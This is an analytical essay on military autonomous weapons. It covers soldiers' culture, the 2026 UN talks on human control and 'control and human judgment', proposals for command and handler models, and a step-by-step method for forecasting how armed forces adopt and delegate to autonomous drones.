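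A leadership that believes its officers are weak has a reason to like autonomous weapons, because software could make up for those officers and headquarters could set the software's limits in advance. Some Chinese writers have gone further. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes an article by Chen Hanghui of the PLA's army command college, who expected combat to become too fast for the human brain, forcing people to hand most decisions to machines.

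Political control could also limit autonomy. A commissar can inspect a weapon's settings before launch but cannot supervise the weapon after it loses its communications link. If it sank the wrong ship during a crisis, it could draw the party's leaders into a war they had not chosen. An officer who expects punishment for such an error may prefer to ask permission, even if he loses the target while waiting.

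Chinese specialists have technical doubts as well. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of their articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found worries about data, sensors, networks and the trustworthiness of military AI. Steckler cites reports that China trains soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. This training gives soldiers good reason to be wary of their own AI.

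These writings are better evidence of what Chinese officers debate than of what a Chinese crew would do. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Writers at its academies are partly trying to win support for their ideas, and newspapers may criticise commanders to promote harder training. Like the Soviet writings on precision weapons, an article predicting machine command may describe far more than any unit is able or allowed to do. Exercise rules showing who may switch on a weapon's autonomous mode would be much better evidence.

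### Orders first, or practice first?

Crews have sometimes adopted a practice before doctrine recommended it, as Patriot crews did when they switched to automatic mode in 1991. Doctrine can also keep recommending a practice that crews have dropped, such as pairing Apaches with Shadow drones.

In other cases, orders came first and behaviour changed within days. This happened after the Air Force restricted Patriot batteries in 2003 and after Israel loosened its restrictions by an order of 7 October 2023. Both orders changed who could approve an attack. Superiors can enforce that kind of change fairly easily because they know whether anyone asked for their approval.

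Doctrine tends to set what is permitted, and to catch up with new methods once they are in use. It has less influence over how carefully people use the authority they have. A rule can require someone to look at each target, but workload, training and superiors largely determine how carefully they look. A hurried Hornet operator and an Israeli officer with 20 seconds for each name are both formally in control, but the quality of human judgement can decline without any change in the written rules.

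The United States is about to write a lot of new doctrine. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for uncrewed and autonomous systems should begin operating by October 2027. The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 4 December 2026 to direct the services on career fields for robotics. The Senate committee's draft would make such a command responsible for doctrine and joint training. Its staff will mostly record good practice if they base their manuals on what experienced crews have learned. Basing them on the strategy's demand for speed may give units permission to delegate before they have learned to notice when the machine is wrong.

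## What does this evidence mean for rules on human control?

Within days, Israel's order of 7 October 2023 changed who could approve a strike. A government can loosen its own restrictions that quickly because nobody outside it has to agree. Campaigners and many governments therefore want an international rule that keeps people in control of autonomous weapons. They have argued about its wording for more than ten years, while armed forces have fielded more of these weapons.

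### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The Pentagon's directive of November 2012 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014.

Requiring "meaningful" human control is different from requiring "appropriate" human judgement. A person may finish judging an attack before the weapon is launched, but control suggests that someone can still affect what happens. "Meaningful" also implies a minimum for every armed force, whereas "appropriate" lets the level fall as far as circumstances seem to justify. A captain who sets his ship's Phalanx gun to automatic on the open sea has plainly used judgement, but it is harder to say whether he has control,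 because the gun may fire before anyone can react.

The United States (2020) also argued in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that the technology could help armed forces comply with the law of war. If so, more human involvement would not always make an attack more lawful.

The UN expert group tried to combine the two ideas in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its November 2024 draft would have banned the use of weapons that operate without such judgement and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By January 2026 the draft still asked for such control but no longer clearly banned weapons that lacked it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for an explicit ban and added that the term mattered less than what it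 described.

Other delegations cared a great deal about the term. In the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the Dutch chair suggested reversing it to "control and human judgment". An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the debate. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. Britain thought human control was only one of several kinds of control that a force needs. Pakistan objected that only people can limit a weapon's area, set its targets or switch it off, and that plain "control" might suggest that a machine could control itself.

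A second dispute mattered more for operators. The chair's draft allowed people to control a weapon directly or indirectly, provided they determined that the attack's expected effects would be lawful. Norway worried that a decision made before activation would then be enough, although the law requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change. Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement while the system operates. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may be seconds away. Norway answered that people would not have to watch constantly, but would only need to be able to apply a judgement whenever the law required one.

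Pakistan best explained why it matters whether a rule requires care, which is a standard of conduct, or capacity, which is an ability to act. If a rule requires only care, a diligent commander can comply with it while using a weapon he cannot restrain.

The report the group adopted on 4 September requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. States agreed to this partly because they could interpret the wording in different ways. Turkey put on record that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. At a later meeting, also transcribed by the United Nations, Russia called human control important but said that states should choose its forms and methods themselves. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

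### The November conference

By September, more than 70 states regarded the expert group's text as a basis for negotiating a treaty, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 had said so in a joint statement. In October the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed negotiating for fifteen days in 2027 and fifteen in 2028 to produce a draft protocol. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, a vote he takes as evidence of broad support for international controls.

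The CCW's review conference met in Geneva the following month. It works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority backed it early in the week. By early on Saturday 21 November, its supporters had given up the promise of a binding protocol, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

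Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a setback. The result can also be read more hopefully, since work continues in a forum that includes Russia and the United States. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically requires human control of autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, and each state decides how much human control that law requires. Treaty supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines, but the main military powers would probably stay out again.

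### What an operator would need

Any of these wordings could reduce an operator's role to pressing a button. To control a use of force, an operator has to understand the system, know the situation, have time to think, have the authority to refuse, and be accountable for the result. Operator culture supports accountability the most of these conditions and time to think the least.

An operator can *understand the system* without reading its code. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) asks for "functional understanding", which would include knowing what the weapon tends to get wrong. Ukrainian crews learn some of this by altering their own drones and complaining to the manufacturers. The Patriot crews of 2003 had never learned how their computer went wrong. Both groups had practised a great deal, so hours of training are a poor measure of understanding.

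The UN text may not help much. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Chile's regret that the revised draft no longer gave explainability the same weight as predictability, reliability and traceability. In another United Nations transcript, a delegate argued that a weapon need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That test is sensible, but somebody has to find out how much predictability and explainability a tired junior soldier needs.

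Networks make weapons even harder for operators to understand. The adopted definition covers weapons and other components "operating together". The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the sensor that finds a target and the software that validates it may change from one attack to the next. Operators can hardly learn how a system behaves if its parts keep changing.

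Operator culture can help or hinder *knowing the situation*. Reaper crews habitually questioned what they saw, but the Predator crew at Uruzgan saw what they expected. An autonomous weapon adds a delay between the person's judgement and the strike. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the time the weapon arrives. It wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, which are much less likely to become civilian in the meantime. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but the chair removed it.

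*Time* is the condition that units give up most readily. Hornet crews on a free hunt and Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on a name worked in units that valued output. Habits such as checking the computer's figures by hand, as the Australian artillery does, slow people down, but a force under pressure can drop them. In air defence, physics causes the shortage of time and no habit will fix it, so people have to do their thinking before activation, when they set the weapon's limits.

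Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the UN text to mention a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make on its own. Norway explained that someone would then have to authorise any further attacks. This would help with a long patrol, but it would not give a hurried operator more time to consider each target. The ICRC noted that the draft measures set no specific thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration, so the same commanders who want more strikes would set them.

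*Authority to refuse* has some support in professional identity and in mission command. But formal authority has little effect if nobody listens. One officer on the Vincennes and the image analysts in the Uruzgan case expressed doubts that reached people who could have stopped the attacks, but their units had no habit of pausing when someone did so.

Soldiers, including Ramos and many of the Finnish staff officers, defend answerability more strongly than any other condition. States largely agree. Peru praised the UN draft for recognising that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

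However, answerability without the other four conditions can be unjust. An Army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot officer for the F/A-18 shooting, although he had followed his training. Stop Killer Robots argues that real accountability requires meaningful control. The Patriot case supports this, and it suggests that before deciding whom to blame, a force should establish that its operators understand the weapon and can stop it.

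### Do rules change practice, or does practice write the rules?

Bode and Watts, who studied air defence, think the standard for human control comes mostly from practice. Supporters of a treaty assume instead that states can agree on a standard and that soldiers will then follow it.

If agreed rules shape military practice, armed forces will change their training and approval levels after their governments sign a treaty, even where this goes against their habits. Forces bound by the treaty will also treat the same weapon differently from forces outside it. If practice shapes the rules, negotiators will object to any wording that would outlaw a weapon their forces already use, and signing will change little about how crews work.

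The talks in Geneva went roughly as the practice view predicts. Singapore used air defence to argue against a duty to keep control during operation. Even the ICRC defended the proposed measures by saying they reflect what armed forces already do with existing autonomous weapons. That may be good tactics, because officers are more likely to accept a rule they recognise. But it also means that a bad practice becomes an argument for a weaker rule once it is common enough.

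But power politics explains the weak text at least as well. Russia and the United States could block any decision, and they might have weakened the rules even for weapons that nobody had yet built. Practice has also sometimes raised the standard, as when the Air Force stopped letting Patriot crews decide whether to fire after the second shooting.

The evidence from war only partly supports the treaty view. British submariners followed the rules on merchant ships in 1939, while the Germans soon ignored them. But the British navy had never much wanted to attack such ships, so the law matched the navy's habits. The mine ban held among its members for more than twenty years, until five states on Russia's border felt they needed mines again.

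Orders have changed behaviour much faster than treaties, so the effect of a treaty on autonomous weapons would depend on how defence ministries implemented it. If each state had to specify who may switch on the autonomous mode and for how long, commanders could enforce those limits like any other order. But if the treaty only required "control and human judgment" and left the rest to states, as Russia prefers, each army would follow its existing habits.

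Researchers could test the two views on weapons whose use is not yet settled, such as the US Air Force's drone wingmen. They could ask crews now what they consider adequate supervision, then ask again after several years of exercises and after any international agreement. If opinions changed before the agreement, practice would be the more likely cause.

### Commanders and handlers

Two proposals from 2026 start from what soldiers already know how to do. In April, Hepworth and colleagues proposed "meaningful human command". They think the idea of "control" implies a fairly simple machine with a person managing its every step, and that it will hold forces back as robots become more capable. They model their proposal on Australian doctrine, which treats control as a narrow authority over how subordinates carry out orders and command as a broader concept that includes responsibility, decision-making,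 leadership and accountability.

A commander would treat a robot somewhat like a subordinate unit under mission command. He would state the purpose and the desired end state, set constraints and decide how much risk to accept. The machine would work out the method while he monitored progress. Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, and for several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context and the machine's role.

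This has several advantages. It uses ideas that officers learn early in their careers, and it focuses on the person who sets the weapon's limits, who often matters more than the operator holding the tablet. It also fits air defence, where nobody can supervise each shot.

But mission command rests on mutual trust and shared understanding, which a drone cannot offer, and an army cannot court-martial a drone that abuses its freedom. Armed forces also practise mission command so differently that "meaningful command" might mean little more than whatever a given army already does. The proposal's criticism of control is also partly out of date. Norway and the ICRC say that human control need not be constant or direct, which leaves little of the micromanagement that the proposal is meant to prevent.

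The proposal's purpose is another reason for caution. Hepworth and colleagues want to help armed forces gain military advantages that they think the older standard obstructs. This aim is legitimate, but it gives them a reason to prefer a looser standard. Their proposal would be safer if it included a minimum requirement, such as that commanders may not use a machine in conditions where it hasn't been tested.

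*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, July 2026) suggests that people should at first treat opaque autonomous systems rather like working dogs, with the soldier as a handler instead of a user. A handler cannot know what a dog is thinking or predict everything it will do, but he learns how it behaves and takes responsibility for bringing it along. Wood thinks this helps close the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody is to blame when a machine makes a choice that no person made.

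Wood's account of trust draws on research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the word to mean being reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. The first two concern performance and the last two concern morals. A drone that always hits the vehicle it aims at may not be designed to hold fire when a family is standing beside it. Another that is designed to hold back near civilians may strike less often, which makes it less reliable as a weapon but more trustworthy in the moral sense. Trust also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that an army in a major war would welcome.

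The handler idea fits how Ukrainian crews came to trust the Hornet, through training and then combat. It could also lead to a useful rule of certifying a particular crew with a particular system, as police forces certify a dog and its handler together.

The analogy has serious limits, and Wood offers it only as a starting point. A handler works with one dog for years, while a Hornet flies once and explodes. Crews can still get to know the model, because its copies behave alike, but a software update could change them all at once. A handler can usually call his dog back, but a crew cannot recall a Hornet once jamming has cut the link. People also have long experience of how dogs go wrong but much less of how target-recognition software does, and the software may fail because of a detail in the image that no person would notice.

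The legal comparison between drones and dogs is also weaker than it looks. A court can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without proof that he meant harm, but a war crimes conviction normally requires intent or knowledge. So a handler might accept responsibility for a drone's mistake without having committed a crime.

Wood hopes that people will eventually see these systems as collaborators. The Patriot shootings are a reason to resist that view, because the crews' problem was that they trusted the machine's output, not that they thought of it as a mere tool. American bomb-disposal technicians named their robots but still insisted that they were tools, which seems a healthier attitude towards a weapon.

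Both proposals would improve answerability, and Wood's would improve understanding. Neither gives an operator more time, or protects one who refuses.

### Can soldiers' reluctance serve as a safeguard?

Soldiers' reluctance has slowed delegation to autonomous weapons in some places. Some opponents of these weapons may hope that soldiers will refuse to use them whatever diplomats decide, but a government that relied on that reluctance would be taking a large risk.

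When reluctant people leave or retire, their replacements may be less wary, as the student officers in Lushenko's surveys were. A recruit whose first drone chooses its own targets may never learn that earlier crews found this strange.

Orders are a harder problem, because soldiers' duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders does not cover an order to switch on a lawful weapon's autonomous mode. Corporal Varga had no legal ground to object when her platoon commander moved the switch. A treaty that banned autonomous attacks on people, as the ICRC proposes, could change that. A soldier would then have a legal ground to refuse to launch one, and the commander who ordered it would be taking the risk. This may be the strongest argument for a clear prohibition over a general duty of control, since a corporal can recognise a banned use more easily than she can tell whether human judgement over an attack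 is inadequate.

Incentives can wear down operators' reluctance to use autonomous weapons, even without an order. Few people will stay reluctant for long if it means missing out on a promotion or, under a scheme like Ukraine's points system, new equipment.

War removes much of operators' remaining reluctance, as it did for Patriot crews in 1991. Most of the reluctance soldiers express today is also about accuracy, so it should fade as the software improves. The case for human control rests on more than accuracy, because a weapon that seldom errs can still attack someone who is surrendering or leave nobody answerable for what it does.

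Reluctance can also be wrong, since people can die in a mass air attack while operators wait for approval. The best safeguard would therefore be the ability to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, rather than a general suspicion of machines. The West Point cadets showed this ability to a modest degree.

Soldiers' doubts are more useful as a warning about a weapon than as a barrier to its use. A unit that leaves the autonomous mode off may know something about the weapon that its developers missed. Armed forces could record each time an operator overrides or refuses to use a system, ask why, and check afterwards whether the operator was right. The US Senate committee's proposed register covers failures and near misses, and could also include refusals. But soldiers will report honestly only if refusing does not harm them, and the diarists who were told to "man up" had good reason to keep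 quiet.

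## How should forecasts of military AI adoption take culture into account?

Forecasts of military AI tend to start from what the technology can do or what a government has promised to buy. Neither shows whether soldiers will use the machines or let them choose targets. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory partly addresses this by considering how much a force must reorganise. The United States has set public goals for uncrewed weapons since 2000, and the results give some idea of how far off a forecast can be because of culture.

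### A third of the fleet

In October 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the aircraft that strike deep behind enemy lines should be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The law's wording, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2006), is "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so the goal was about fielding machines, not delegating decisions to them. It was also partly a tactic. According to *Warplanes* (Cole 2000), Senator John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, conceded that the services would be starting from scratch but thought that "laying down a marker" would push them.

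The services missed both targets, even though the American inventory of uncrewed aircraft grew more than 40-fold between 2002 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems*. Nearly all the types in large supply were for surveillance or hunting insurgents, and the Navy's carrier strike drone was still in development.

The main early attempt at a deep-strike drone was a joint Air Force and Navy programme called J-UCAS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long Range Strike and the JUCAS* reports that the Pentagon ended the Air Force's part and told the service to use the technology in its next strike aircraft, for which it requested about $1.2 billion. According to *who killed the killer drone redux* (2006), some industry insiders believed that the Air Force wanted to keep pilots in bomber cockpits "no matter what". When the Air Force later dropped the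 planned successor to its Predators and Reapers, it said, "At this point we do not see a need." It planned to watch the Navy's strike drone instead, according to Armed Forces Journal's *unloved aerial vehicles*. The Navy then chose a tanker rather than a strike drone.

Turner, who studied the strike drone, notes that the Navy was reluctant despite 15 years of research, a well-funded path into service and clear guidance from the defence secretary and Congress, so lack of money does not explain its choice well. But even an enthusiastic service would probably have missed the 2010 date, because advanced aircraft often take about twenty years to develop and this one began almost from nothing. Culture better explains why the goal still looked distant long afterwards. By 2020 the uncrewed share of Air Force aircraft had levelled off at 6 per cent, which CSIS's *U.S. Military Forces in FY 2020* attributes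 partly to doubts about how drones would cope with a major power's defences. Those doubts were reasonable for aircraft like the Reaper. In 2026 the Air Force still planned around crewed bombers and fighters, with drones as decoys and extra shooters, according to the Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower*.

The Pentagon's forecasters were also too optimistic. In a 2005 plan, they projected that drones would fly air-to-air missions as early as 2020 and start to do the work of the F-15 and F-16 by 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?*. In 2026, the Air Force was still test-firing missiles from its drone wingmen.

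Technology and cost explain most of the failure to meet the one-third goal for ground vehicles. The Army's Future Combat Systems was supposed to include four kinds of ground robot, one of them an armed vehicle weighing five to six tons (Government Executive, *System of Systems*, 2005). In April 2009 the defence secretary halted the programme's crewed vehicles and told the Army to start a new crewed design (U.S. Army, *Army Modernization White Paper 2009*, 2009). Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, later called the one-third goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult (Defense Daily, *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*). She had an interest in blaming the technology rather than her own service, but technical limits have persisted even in Ukraine, where soldiers badly want ground robots. In 2026 those robots could still drive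 themselves only for short stretches.

### Replicator

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to deliver "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Steckler recounts that it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while many Ukrainian drones cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, had not given the programme its own budget line because she wanted to avoid "new bureaucracy". The money came through the services instead, and they made the Replicator team use the services' existing contracts. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its warhead. The officials had some incentive to blame the system around them, but their account is specific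 and fits the outcome. American factories were also short of capacity, and initial testing had not prepared the Switchblade for the jamming it met in Ukraine.

Culture may have influenced which drones the programme bought. A committee of the services chose them, and Steckler thinks pressure to spend quickly may have led it towards the kind of costly weapon the Pentagon has long relied on. The choice affected how many drones the programme could buy, since $100 million buys 1,000 Switchblades or 100,000 drones at $1,000 each. But even a committee without a habit of buying costly weapons would have faced high prices, because American weapons are not allowed to use Chinese components. One manufacturer said this made drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build in the United States.

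The same armed forces can buy quickly. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Service culture cannot have changed much in that time, so it is unlikely to be the main reason Replicator fell short. Culture could matter more for the drones that did arrive, because they came with no new doctrine and units had to work out how to use them.

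### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his main example. He argues that a total war with an equally strong enemy would lower most but not all of them.

| Barrier | An example Steckler gives | What he expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
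| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apaches with Shadows for a decade | Leaders cling to familiar weapons at first, then give way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts | Decisions speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk | These are among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but missing components stay missing |
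| Testing | The Fire Scout, a drone helicopter, first flew within a year or so of its contract but needed six more years to be cleared for operations | Tests get shorter, but commanders still demand basic safety |
| Integration | Army crews of larger drones need at least a year of schooling | It stays complex however urgent the war |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited up to an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan | Some steps speed up, but leaders keep their authority over force |

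His historical examples support the claim that war cannot remove every barrier. The United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but it had already spent two years supplying other countries' war efforts. It rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Enthusiasm does not remove the need for training either. Ukraine badly wanted F-16s, and Washington agreed in May 2023 that it should get them, but the first jets arrived 15 months later and took several more months to have a visible effect.

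A smaller war may change military culture much less than a war for survival. Steckler's evidence that war overcomes cultural resistance comes mainly from Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, and he accepts that an American war overseas might not put the same pressure on officers. American troops in Iraq urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and Steckler blames delays of several years for hundreds of deaths.

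The list does not measure how much each barrier matters, and culture also affects barriers listed in other rows. In 2024 the captain of a US warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Steckler counts this as an integration problem, since the Navy had provided neither doctrine nor training for the system. Another researcher might attribute the delay to naval culture or good sense. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told Steckler that culture is both the "foundation of, and the wrapper around" everything else. Even if he is right, forecasters can do little with so broad a cause. They can learn more by asking how culture affects each decision that a weapon's adoption depends on.

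### A worked example

A forecaster can split adoption into steps and estimate the chance of each one, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) supports this separation, describing buying military AI and building troops' trust in it as related but distinct challenges.

The numbers below are illustrative. They are for an imaginary drone that can choose its own targets, over perhaps five years.

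| Step | Peace | Major war | War divided by peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone works | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| If it works, the force buys it in quantity | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| If the force buys it, units use it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| If units use it, commanders let it attack without approval of each target | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| All four | 0.07 | 0.39 | 5.4 |

The probability is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 7 per cent, in peace and 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 39 per cent, in war. Two forecasters could agree on every number and still seem to disagree about whether the force will "adopt" the drone, because they mean different things by the word. In peace, the chance that the force has a working drone and buys it in quantity is 48 per cent. The chance that units also use it is 24 per cent, and the chance that commanders also let it attack by itself is about 7 per cent.

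Permission matters most in this forecast because it has the lowest probability. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 in peace would add 2.4 percentage points to the final result, while the same increase in the chance that the drone works, the step that limits the forecast least, would add only 0.9. Permission also contributes most to the difference between peace and war, since its probability doubles from one to the other.

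The wartime figure for permission is also the easiest to challenge. Ukraine has bought and used drones on a huge scale, but in the best-documented cases its crews still confirm each target. If permission stayed at 0.3 in wartime, the result would be 19 per cent instead of 39, and war would have changed what the force owned and used far more than what it delegated to machines.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, which is hard to do when one cause affects several steps. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a major war during the five years. Weighting the peace and war results accordingly gives 0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × 38.9, or about 13.5 per cent. A forecaster who first averaged each step across peace and war, and then multiplied the averages, would get 0.8 × 0.66 × 0.58 × 0.36, or about 11 per cent. This is too low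 because war raises the probabilities of several steps together. If a force has just bought thousands of drones, a war is more likely to be under way, so its units are also more likely to use them. More than half of the 13.5 per cent comes from the war case, even though war is unlikely, so the forecast of delegation depends heavily on the estimated chance of war.

Culture can link the steps in the same way. A service that dislikes a drone may buy few, train its crews badly and forbid the autonomous mode. A fatal accident could lower both trust and permission, as the Patriot shootings did. But culture can also make one step more likely and another less likely. Fighter pilots who welcome a drone wingman because it supports their own aircraft may be the least willing to let it choose whom to attack. Applying a single "culture discount" to the final number would therefore be a mistake.

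### Signs that a culture is changing

New specialist careers show that a force expects to keep a technology. On 2 October 2026 ten soldiers became the US Army's first robotics technicians after a 19-week course, and they will advise commanders of brigades and special forces groups (Lawrence 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). During the course they built drones that navigate without GPS or radio. A senior special forces warrant officer said robotics could not be "an additional hat" for soldiers who already had another job (Fletcher 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). Candidates had to pass interviews, a psychological assessment and a technical test, and one graduate said he "began chasing it immediately" when he heard of the programme. By contrast, the Air Force filled many of its early Predator crews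 with pilots who did not want to go.

The robotics job is still a very small special operations pilot scheme, though the Army says it is expanding it. By comparison, hundreds of soldiers joined a new space operations field at about the same time, according to *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* (Slayton, 2026). The robotics job is held by warrant officers, technical experts who do not normally rise to general, so it does not create the path to senior command that Rosen's theory requires. A separate AI career field for commissioned officers might create that path. The Army planned to move its first officers into that field by the end of September 2026, according to MOAA's *Army Stands Up AI, Machine-Learning Career Field for Officers*, but Steckler expects the field's graduate-level requirements to produce too few officers.

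A forecaster should wait for the promotion lists before treating a new job title as a change in status. Promotions take longer to observe, but they are harder to fake. The Air Force's career field for drone pilots did not improve their promotion rates, and enlisted drone operators still do the menial chores that come with their rank. The robotics technicians are too new to have a promotion record, but Steckler reports that an older scheme, the Army's Artificial Intelligence Scholar programme, has produced worse promotion results than the Army as a whole.

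Training hours show how seriously a force takes the skill. The Army's course on small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, while the Marine Corps has six drone courses of between two and fifteen days. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a pilot of small attack drones needs about three months to become minimally effective. In 2026 the Army also tried out a three-week course for officers and senior sergeants who will lead units with robots (U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*). That course could matter more than extra flying lessons if, as an article from the Modern War Institute argues, the Army is now short of people who can combine autonomous systems with the rest of a force, not of people who can fly a drone. The Patriot shootings are a reason to also count the hours that crews spend practising on cases where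 the computer is wrong.

The equipment that units leave behind is probably the best evidence of what they think of it, and the hardest to collect. An officer told Steckler why his unit had not used its Shadow drones on deployment, but only in May 2026, after the Army had ended the programme. It is easier to see when units seek out equipment. The 25th Infantry Division has a thirteen-person workshop that builds and tests its own drones, which suggests that at least some soldiers want more drones than the Army supplies.

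Brigade trials are weaker evidence of adoption, because soldiers in a trial use what they are given. In August 2026 troops at Fort Bragg tested drone swarms, autonomous trucks and robots that clear a path through obstacles, all together on the same problem. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) cites two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, who argue that autonomy will matter only when a brigade has enough systems to change how the whole formation fights. Another brigade experimented with autonomous ground vehicles for moving supplies (Dibernardo and Rowland, 2026, *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and the Sustainment Problem*). The Army had opened an acquisition office for autonomy in February, after years of separate robotics projects had failed to produce systems that work together without extra labour for soldiers (Inside Unmanned Systems,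 *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*). A brigade asking to take its robots to the next exercise, when nobody requires it, would be better evidence than a successful demonstration.

Approval rules bear most directly on delegation, and they have changed least. At Fort Bragg, a turret for shooting down drones fired only with human authorisation. In October the Army tested robots at Fort Knox that can hunt targets and coordinate attacks (Campbell and Slayton, 2026, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*), but we can't tell from a capability who may switch it on in battle. Steckler writes that rules of engagement for autonomous systems do not yet exist. A published rule letting a company commander or a sergeant permit attacks without approval of each target would be a strong reason to raise the last number in the forecast.

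Funding has changed faster than any of these signs. The Army requested $726 million for small drones in 2026, up from $98.4 million the year before (Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?*). This increase is a good reason to raise the estimate for purchase, but only a weak reason to raise the estimates for use and permission.

Forecasters will soon be able to test this approach on two Army goals. The Army plans to field its first platoons that combine soldiers and robots by 2027 (The Washington Times, 2025), and its new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command has made several kinds of autonomous system a priority for fielding by fiscal 2028. A single prediction of "success" would not show where adoption failed, so it would help to record separate predictions now for whether the Army delivers the machines, whether platoons choose to use them, and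 whether anyone lets them fire without approval.

### Does a short delay matter?

There is a good case that culture delays adoption only briefly. Ukrainian commanders doubted small attack drones and later fibre-optic ones, but gave way when front-line units demanded them. The Air Force's resistance to the Predator may also have been shorter than its critics say. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gates Versus the Air Force* reports Gates's complaint that in 2007 the service flew only eight Predator patrols and "had no plans to increase those numbers". It also reports the reply of Michael Moseley, the chief of staff he dismissed, that he had already asked for authority to buy more and had told the manufacturer, "We'll take all you can make." Both men were defending their records, but even by Gates's account, a determined defence secretary ended the delay within a few years.

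The argument that delays in adopting weapons decide wars depends on how long a war lasts. Ukraine had time to correct its mistakes because Russia did not win in 2022. Steckler warns that an American war with China may not allow time to adjust, and that what the United States has already built and practised with will matter far more than what it improvises. A year of hesitation over a new drone is a setback in a four-year war but could lose a six-week one. Integration adds to the delay, because crews cannot start training with a weapon until their commanders stop resisting it.

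Steckler's argument is stronger for buying and training than for delegating. Building factories and training skilled crews takes years, but a commander can change an approval rule in an afternoon, as Israel did in October 2023. A force that buys autonomous drones and trains with them in peacetime, but still has a person approve each target, loses little of its ability to delegate later. Delay can also save lives. In Vietnam, the United States rushed the M-16 rifle into service, and marines had to fight with a weapon that often failed.

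A rival's delays matter too. If Chinese commanders distrust their own AI as much as some Chinese specialists do, American hesitation would be less of a disadvantage than a comparison with a perfectly efficient rival suggests. A forecast of who gains from autonomous weapons should therefore estimate when each side's units will be able to use them well, which may be years after the first delivery.
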